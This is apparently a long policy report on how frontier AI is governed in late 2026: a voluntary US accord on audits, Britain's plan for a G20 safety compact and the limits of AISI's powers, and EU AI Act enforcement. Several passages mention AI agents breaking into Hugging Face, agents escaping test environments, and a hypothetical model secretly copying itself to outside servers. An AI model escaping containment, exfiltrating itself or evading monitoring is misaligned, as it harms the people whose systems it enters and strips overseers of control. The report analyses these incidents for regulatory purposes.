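A business customer might try another argument, promissory estoppel. If a hospital bought a model because the developer had promised an outside audit, and then lost money because no audit took place, a court could hold the developer to its promise. The hospital would have to prove that the promise was definite and that relying on it was reasonable. A promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is much more definite than a promise of "robust internal controls".

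The accord may matter most as evidence in a negligence case. The signatories wrote that these controls and audits were "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". If one of them skipped the audit and its model then broke into a hospital's network, the hospital's lawyers would surely quote that statement to argue that a careful developer would have had the audit done. The court could consider the statement but would not have to treat it as the legal standard. A negligence claim also requires harm, so a developer could face one for skipping an audit only after an accident.

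### Who oversees the accord

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) names Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as chair of the White House's AI task force. Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, so he knows how the government supervises company auditors. His current job gives him access to intelligence about threats, but no power to inspect or fine an AI company.

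The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, which would run to about mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers. The advisers will examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them.

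The December deadlines were the next step, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), relaying reporting by Semafor, still describes the accord as nonbinding. Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. The deadlines nevertheless make the pledge easier to monitor, because from 1 January 2027 journalists can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

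Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the companies never defined who is qualified to do the assessments they promised, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work, or limit the audit to a few easy questions, and still say it had kept its promise. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but her point is sound. Since 2002, after the collapse of Enron, American law has barred accounting firms from designing financial systems for the listed companies they audit.

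Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. The companies could fill this gap themselves, since they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Until someone does, all six companies may report successful audits that have little in common.

### Supporters and critics

The administration presents the absence of regulation as a strength. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump argued that frontier models were too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, which is in tension with the pledge to bring in outside auditors.

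In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" and sees it as a path towards a self-regulation standard. But he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

One reasonable argument for starting with self-regulation is that nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier model looks like, so a statute written in 2026 could require the wrong method for years. Companies that try several methods will learn which ones work. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. The argument for self-regulation depends on the companies sharing what they learn, and they have not promised to publish it.

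Safety advocates doubt the next step will come. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Congress is at an impasse, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said progress in AI had made an earlier congressional report on possible laws obsolete. Meanwhile, supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, have tried to stop the states from acting instead.

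Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). This seems the most useful of the proposed changes. Suppose an auditor finds, a month before a planned release, that the company's monitoring would miss a model that was copying itself to outside servers. Under the accord, the auditor tells a committee of the board, whose members may be independent of management but still owe their duties to a company that would lose money by waiting. An agency would not have that conflict of interest, but it would need a law before it could stop the release.

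Sacks replied that existing security laws would punish companies that neglect these problems. The advocates answer that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Both are probably right. The threat of punishment may be enough to make companies careful about ordinary data breaches, but it is much less adequate for a catastrophe that a company could not pay for.

### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce either pledge

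The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would probably base a deception case on what the companies told the public about their pledges rather than on the promise to the president. Several companies made such public statements. Anthropic, for instance, has a page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

Most of the 2023 pledge is too vague for the FTC to enforce. The agency could hardly prove that a company had failed to "advance privacy". It would have a better chance with the promise to limit access to model weights to employees who need them for their job. The study by Wang and colleagues would not prove a breach, because a score of zero may only mean that a company disclosed nothing. But the FTC can demand internal documents, so it could find out whether the company kept its promise.

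The 2026 accord gives the agency clearer facts to work with. A company would be making a specific false statement if it announced in January that it had an independent auditor when it had none or had hired its own consultant. If it admitted that it was late, the agency would have little deception to pursue. The accord's wording on board committees, "will aim to", commits companies to almost nothing.

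An audit is also more likely than most safety promises to affect customers' choices, and the FTC would have to show such an effect. Desai writes that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed it and what they examined. The FTC can protect business customers like these as well as individual consumers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can obtain an order governing the company's conduct, then seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about the privacy of their information, under an order that required outside assessments of its privacy practices for 20 years. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC could make a voluntary AI audit compulsory in the same way, but only after the company had deceived someone, and the penalty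 might come years later.

A case would also depend on whether the FTC chose to bring it. Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. When he listed the bodies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC, although it was already investigating the leading developers. If the FTC did not act on a broken pledge, state attorneys general could still bring similar cases under their own consumer-protection laws.

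## Britain's decision to seek a global agreement before a domestic law

A British prime minister with a Commons majority can usually turn a promise about AI into law, which an American president cannot do alone. Labour won a large majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. By December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to create them, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted other countries to agree on common safeguards first.

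### From the white paper to the missing bill

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers set out five principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. They did not put the principles into law at first, because they thought rigid requirements might hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology. Relying on existing regulators can work fairly well for an AI tool that reads X-rays, since Britain already has a regulator for medical devices, but it works less well for a general-purpose model, because no regulator is responsible for the company that trains it. In February 2024 the same government accepted that the most capable systems would eventually need mandatory rules, but it wanted to understand the risks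 better before legislating.

Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech a month later, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and it did not list an AI bill. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November that he would legislate the following year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. According to ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations on AI and growth, also promised to make AISI a statutory body.

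The government did not introduce its AI bill in 2025. In February, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Kyle then spoke of a wider bill that would also deal with copyright. By January 2026, the government had returned to an approach close to the white paper's. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that existing regulators would oversee AI, informed by AISI's findings.

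Parliament began to press harder that autumn. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" and complained that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. The committee wanted dedicated legislation. The government replied on 20 November, six days after the usual two-month deadline, and stressed the continuing role of existing regulators.

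The human rights committee asked for much more than Labour had promised in 2024. Its concerns included software that profiles prisoners and cameras that recognise faces in public places. Britain can regulate these uses alone, because its police forces will not move abroad to avoid the rules. Even a very good global agreement on frontier models would therefore leave most of the committee's concerns unaddressed.

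More than 70 MPs and peers wanted a narrower but stricter law. They asked Burnham to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In a letter published by UK Parliament, a parliamentary committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

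Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told an audience at Labour's party conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A lawyer who spoke to Breese thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but it probably commits no crime.

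Copyright also does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. If Narayan is right that nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, the danger to the British public will come from models built elsewhere, which his argument does not cover.

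### What Burnham proposed in November 2026

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and was not very interested in AI at first. In September he told the United Nations that he would make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that he wanted G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in that city. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit dates as 27 and 28 November 2027.

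A letter AISI sent the day before had alarmed Burnham. The institute's directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also said that current safety techniques had significant limitations, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

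Burnham offered the committee four principles, which Downing Street calls guardrails. Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked the questions on AI and published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

**Control** means that AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Negotiators would have to decide whom a control requirement binds and at what stage it applies. An operator might be able to switch off a public chatbot in seconds but take days to notice that an internal model was changing its own training code.

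**Transparency** means that developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents rapidly. Burnham did not say how rapidly, but his government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Independent verification would let outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the companies. They would see far more there than an evaluator who gets a finished model for a week, but only if the developer could not dismiss them or edit what they publish. Byrne immediately raised this problem, telling Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about Anthropic's use of AI to keep AI safe.

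**AI for good** covers spreading the benefits of AI, for example in medicine, and keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them. The second aim may be the hardest to negotiate, because companies in several G20 countries, including France and China, publish models that anyone can download, and nobody can control who uses them after that.

AISI's job is to make these principles more technical. 10 Downing Street announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026. A good standard could settle much of what Burnham left open, such as how to test whether an operator can stop a model, or which events count as incidents. Writing the first draft would also give AISI some influence over the rest of the negotiation, although it can only propose standards.

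### Where the order of events comes from

The claim that a global agreement must come before a British law rests on one answer that Burnham gave at the same hearing. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that when the committee asked about a dedicated AI bill, he "indicated that establishing common international principles should precede further national legislation". The quoted words are the magazine's paraphrase. Downing Street's announcement covers the compact and the cyber security bill but does not mention an AI bill.

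The closest thing to a formal policy statement came two months earlier. Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", while Britain worked with partners abroad to understand frontier risks. He neither ruled out a law nor made one conditional on a treaty or a summit. "International first" therefore fairly describes what the government is doing, but it is not a staged plan. Ministers have not said how much agreement they would need before introducing a bill, or what they would do if the summit failed. Business Quarter confirms that they have set no timetable.

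### The government's reasons

The government's first reason is that Britain cannot control frontier AI alone. A British statute could not stop an American company from training a dangerous model in Texas. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who led a Commons debate on the subject in November, urged Burnham to seek common rules for much the same reason. "AI systems do not respect national borders," he said, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

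This is a strong argument for an international agreement, but a weaker one for delaying a domestic law. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can already fine technology companies, including those based abroad, up to £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The American message board 4chan refused to pay an Ofcom fine in 2025 and sued the regulator in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would find it much harder to ignore a fine because they have staff and paying customers in Britain.

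The second reason is that Britain might lose investment and early access to new models if its rules are strict. Before meeting Donald Trump in September, Burnham said he would reassure him that Britain planned a measured approach (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The worry has some basis, since Meta withheld a new model from the European Union in 2024, citing uncertainty about its regulations. But a modest British law would add little to the large developers' obligations in California and the European Union, which already require them to write safety frameworks. Some of these developers now want legislation. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published principles for an AI law that include testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

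Ministers also think expertise gives Britain influence. Burnham told reporters that AISI's knowledge, together with the country's ties to the United States, the European Union and China, could make Britain an "honest broker". The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts AISI's annual budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives roughly $10 million. Britain also chairs the international network of government testing bodies. In early December Narayan was in Delhi seeking India's help with common technical standards, according to ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*.

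Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He told the United Nations that small working groups had agreed principles which each country then implemented, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). The comparison is useful, but it doesn't support delaying a domestic law. As with the Basel accords, regulators already had powers over the banks, whereas no British body has such powers over frontier developers. Parliament also passed the Banking Act, which gave the authorities new powers to take over failing banks, seven weeks before Gordon Brown hosted the G20's London summit in 2009. It is not obvious why Burnham could not also legislate at home and negotiate international rules in the same year.

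The compact may also fail to include the United States, the country that matters most. Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails, and the United States had already declined to join France's G7 proposal. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, reports that few people know what form the compact will take. One senior figure told Politico that Britain would need something close to a "coalition of the willing". If the United States stayed out, Britain would still need its own law for American developers.

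Some evidence suggests that the government is selective about which international agreements it joins. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reports that in September it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory checks before release. It is unclear whether Britain signed the Paris Call in November. A government may have good reasons to prefer a text it can shape itself, but a general preference for international action would not explain these choices.

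### What Parliament gives up by waiting

When a government introduces a bill, it has to publish the exact wording. MPs and peers debate it, take evidence from companies and critics, and can propose changes to every clause. With an AI bill, they might shorten the deadline for reporting an incident or give outside evaluators a right to publish. The Manchester Compact will not go through this process. Diplomats will settle its text, though select committees can question Burnham about it, as they did in November.

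Parliament's role after the summit would depend on the compact's legal form. If it is a treaty that needs ratification, a 2010 act normally requires the government to lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The Commons can block ratification for as long as MPs keep voting against it, but they cannot amend the treaty. If the compact is a non-binding declaration, which seems more likely given how G20 leaders usually work, the act does not apply and the government does not have to offer a vote.

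Parliament also loses the chance to attach penalties. The G20 has no court or inspectors, so a developer that ignored the compact would face only what each country's law imposed, which in Britain is currently very little.

Seeking a global agreement first could delay a domestic law considerably. The Online Safety Bill took 19 months to become law, and another 17 passed before its first main duties could be enforced. If the government waits for the summit, introduces an AI bill in January 2028 and moves at the same speed, the bill would pass in August 2029, the latest month in which the next general election can take place, and would take effect in January 2031. The online safety law was unusually long and controversial, and a bill about a handful of companies should go faster. Even so, a delay of a few months could push it past the election and leave the next government to decide whether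 to start again.

Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait until the summit to act. If AISI is even roughly right about the pace of AI, a safeguard agreed in late 2027 may come too late for the models it worries about most.

Waiting has one advantage, which is that the law can reflect newer concerns. Legislators in 2024 would probably have focused on models released to the public, whereas much of the concern in late 2026 was about models that companies use internally to build newer models. Parliament can keep a law current without waiting by putting the basic duties in the act and letting ministers update the technical thresholds by regulation, with a vote on important changes.

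The government may already be seeking powers over foreign AI developers without waiting for the G20. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI. A clause added to a cyber security bill tends to get less attention than a bill on AI would, so Parliament could grant strong powers after a short debate.

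### What AISI can and cannot require

De Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026) direct the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Sunak's government created the institute in 2023 without an act of Parliament. Ministers renamed it the same way in February 2025, and could merge or close it without asking MPs.

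The institute's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with their developers. Developers have reasons to cooperate: the institute's staff can find dangerous flaws before criminals do, and a company benefits if it can say a government has tested its model. But a developer can stop cooperating at any time. By September 2026, Anthropic had reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* relates this to doubts about whether Britain's cooperative approach is enough. The Financial Times had reported the decision, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

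Based on those reports, Anthropic broke no British law. AISI could ask again, complain to ministers or test the model once the public could use it. By then, everyone else would also have access to any dangerous ability, and the public version's filters might prevent AISI from seeing what the model can do without them.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, identified this problem twelve days before Burnham's hearing. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. A statute could change AISI's position roughly as follows.

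| Task | AISI in late 2026 | What Parliament could add |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Only if the developer agrees | A right to demand access, with a fine for refusal |
| See a company's own test results | Only what the company shares | A power to demand documents |
| Learn about an incident | When the company or someone else reports it | A duty to report within a fixed time |
| Delay or stop a release | No power | A power to stop, with an appeal to a court |

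Making AISI a "statutory body" would not alone do any of this. Parliament could pass an act that gave the institute a legal existence, a board and a secure budget, but no right to see any model. That would still be useful, since ministers could no longer close it or change its purpose on their own, but it would not have given the institute access when Anthropic reportedly withheld its model.

Giving AISI compulsory powers could also make engineers less open with it. They may speak openly now because AISI cannot punish their employer, and might send every question to a lawyer if it could. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the powers to a separate regulator, which would ask AISI to do the testing when a developer refused to cooperate. Most companies would presumably continue to work with AISI voluntarily, knowing that the regulator could use its powers if they stopped.

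A British statute could also conflict with American orders. In June 2026 the United States made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. If it did so again while a British regulator was demanding access, the company could not obey both governments and would probably obey the American one. An international agreement could resolve that conflict in a way a British law could not, which is perhaps the best argument for the Manchester Compact. That argument does not apply to the ordinary case, in which a developer prefers not to share a model. Parliament could deal with that case in a short bill on access and incident reporting, and leave the shared thresholds to the G20.

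## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union is an international venue that can also make law. Its 27 governments negotiate with one another, but the regulations they adopt with the European Parliament bind companies directly. National parliaments do not have to implement a regulation first, a step at which a safety treaty can fail. Most regulations need only a qualified majority of governments, so one country usually cannot hold up the others as the United States did in the G7. The AI Act is such a regulation, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces its rules on the most capable models.

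### From the 2021 proposal to enforcement

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act mainly addressed particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or recognising faces. Lawmakers added general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, after generative AI had spread, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct to govern these models, but Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the negotiators agreed on some that December.

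| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | – |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a political agreement | 2 years 7 months |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code of practice | 4 years 2 months |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on general-purpose models begin to apply | 4 years 3 months |
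| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |

That is a long time, but counting all of it against the rules on frontier models is a little unfair, because ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022. The Commission could enforce rules on the models behind such products three years and eight months later.

The European Commission's questions and answers on the code give developers until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. One of these is Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of the British legislators' letter to Google.

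### What the law requires

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. A developer that releases a model under an open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

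Developers must notify the Commission of models above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, but they may argue that a model is less capable than the computing power used to train it suggests. Article 55 adds four duties for these models. Developers must test the models, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks the models could pose across the Union. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the models and the computers that hold them against cyberattacks.

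These duties are very general. Article 55 does not specify how many testers to hire, how long to give them or when a delay becomes "undue".

### How the code fills in the details

The code of practice answers many of these questions. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. They wrote three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

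Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes its framework, then examines each new model for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it set in advance. It sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. Afterwards, it has two days to make a first report if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

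The code of practice includes a rule similar to the Seoul stopping rule. Each company still chooses its own criteria, but it now has to show its reasoning to a regulator that can object.

The AI Office has also begun to limit how far companies can measure a model's risk against what competitors already offer. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes a July 2026 meeting between signatories and the AI Office, which said that companies may rely on such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict evidence and procedures. It also said that risk assessments can take into account how people use a model, as well as tests before release. No one at the Seoul or Paris summits had the job of interpreting the summit texts in this way.

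Signing the code is voluntary, and a company may withdraw at any time, but its duties under the Act remain. If a signatory dropped the code as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it would still have to satisfy the Commission that it was managing its risks.

Signing the code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission will mostly check whether a signatory follows the code, and must take the signatory's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. A company that does not sign has to prove compliance by other means, and the Commission warns in its guidance on signing that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission also suggests that the company do a gap analysis, comparing its own measures with those in the code, so even a company that rejects the code may have to work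 through it in detail.

The Act legally presumes compliance only for companies that follow official European standards, which have yet to replace the code of practice. A company that signs the code can therefore still face enforcement.

### Who signed and who refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, names 21 full signatories in the September 2026 version of its list, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. An earlier version had 28 names, but the eight no longer listed were not frontier developers. No Chinese developer is on either version.

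Google signed the code but worried that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, and that some requirements might expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the rules on copyright and transparency. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation.

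On 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published, Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission says the code imposes no obligations and only helps companies meet the ones they already have.

Meta has a point on at least one detail. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts to test them. Article 55 requires testing but does not specify that outsiders must do it, and the Act's preamble mentions internal testing as an alternative. The stricter requirement comes from the code. If the Commission uses the code to interpret the law, a company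 cannot entirely avoid the code's requirements by declining to sign it. This may well be good for safety, since a developer has obvious reasons to test its own model leniently, but it makes the code less voluntary than the Commission suggests.

### The enforcement ladder

The AI Office might read a developer's report on a new model and doubt that the model's filters would stop people from getting help with a biological weapon. In that case, it can begin with a "structured dialogue" with the company, but it does not have to.

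A request for information is usually the first formal step. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the company's test results and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must explain why it is asking, set a deadline and mention the possible fines for a misleading answer.

**An evaluation** comes next if the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 92* lets the Office, after consulting a board of member states, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logs, so that the company can't see which questions the testers asked. Britain's AISI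 has no comparable powers. When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

Corrective measures follow under Article 93. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, in this case with better filters. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined. If the developer offers better filters during the dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.

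In urgent cases, the procedural rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens a case, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law. A developer might well challenge such an interim order. The Act's own articles on requests, evaluations, measures and fines do not mention interim orders, so the developer could argue that the Commission had used procedural rules to give itself a new power.

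Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Below that threshold the cap is €15 million, which is 7.5 percent of turnover for a company with a turnover of €200 million.

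Before fining a developer for an intentional or negligent breach, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, but each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, which is extended while a case is before the Court.

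The Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The public may therefore already be using a model while officials are still asking questions about it, unless the Commission acts unusually early.

### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler is probably right, because his company represents AI providers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday.

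In one set of requests, the AI Office asked developers, including some of the world's most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that the requests reached Chinese companies. It describes all 30 as answering questions about safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that most were answering questions about copyright and training data.

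Article 91, which covers models, requires the provider to supply the information, even though the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which sounds optional. According to Mondaq, companies may decline to answer a simple request about certain AI systems, but Article 91 has no such exception.

The Commission took a harder tone in September, after further reports of AI agents escaping their test environments. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

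On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

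She said the next step could be a formal investigation. Uuk's account of 24 November and Mätzler's of 2 December describe only requests for information, and there is no public sign of an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine under these rules by then. On 2 December the Commission did question Apple, Google and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, but it did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

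A case about the escaped agents could also raise a difficult legal question, because the incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market, so a developer could argue that the Commission has no authority over an unreleased model.

Article 55 of the AI Act covers risks that arise from a model's development, and Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life cycle. The European Commission says they can also cover a model that a company uses internally, if that use is essential to a product for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. The rules would probably cover a model that runs part of a public chatbot, but it is less clear whether they would cover one that a developer uses only to help build its next model. Many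 safety researchers worry most about that kind of use.

### The main criticisms

The Act is clearly slow, and even the code came out more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission's remedy is to keep the law general and update the code, which it will review at least every two years. That is sensible, but signatories have to sign each new version for it to apply to them. If the AI Office proposed much stricter rules for internal models, a company could stay with the version it had already signed, and the Commission would have to decide how much weight to give that signature.

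The AI Office is also small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

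Her advice seems right, because thirty-eight safety specialists could supervise perhaps ten developers reasonably well but could not also check every small company that publishes a model. The Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced an Oxford computer scientist as lead adviser and a secure channel for whistleblowers. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

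Those test environments matter because most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from its developer. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with stronger measures where necessary, including fines and removal from the market.

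Whether the Commission will fine AI developers may depend partly on the US government. In July 2026 the Commission announced fines of €890 million against Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act. Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission might hesitate to fine OpenAI or Anthropic if it expected the US to respond with tariffs. So far the evidence is mixed. The Commission did fine Google, and it has questioned both AI developers twice, but a request for information places little burden on a company. A Commission official described the aim as "constructive dialogue" with providers, which could mean sound supervision or avoiding a confrontation. It is too early to tell, since even a well-run investigation would probably not have produced a fine within four months.

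The 2026 omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delays the rules on high-risk uses of AI, in fields such as employment, education and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027. It delays them from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the official reason is that the necessary technical standards and support were not ready.

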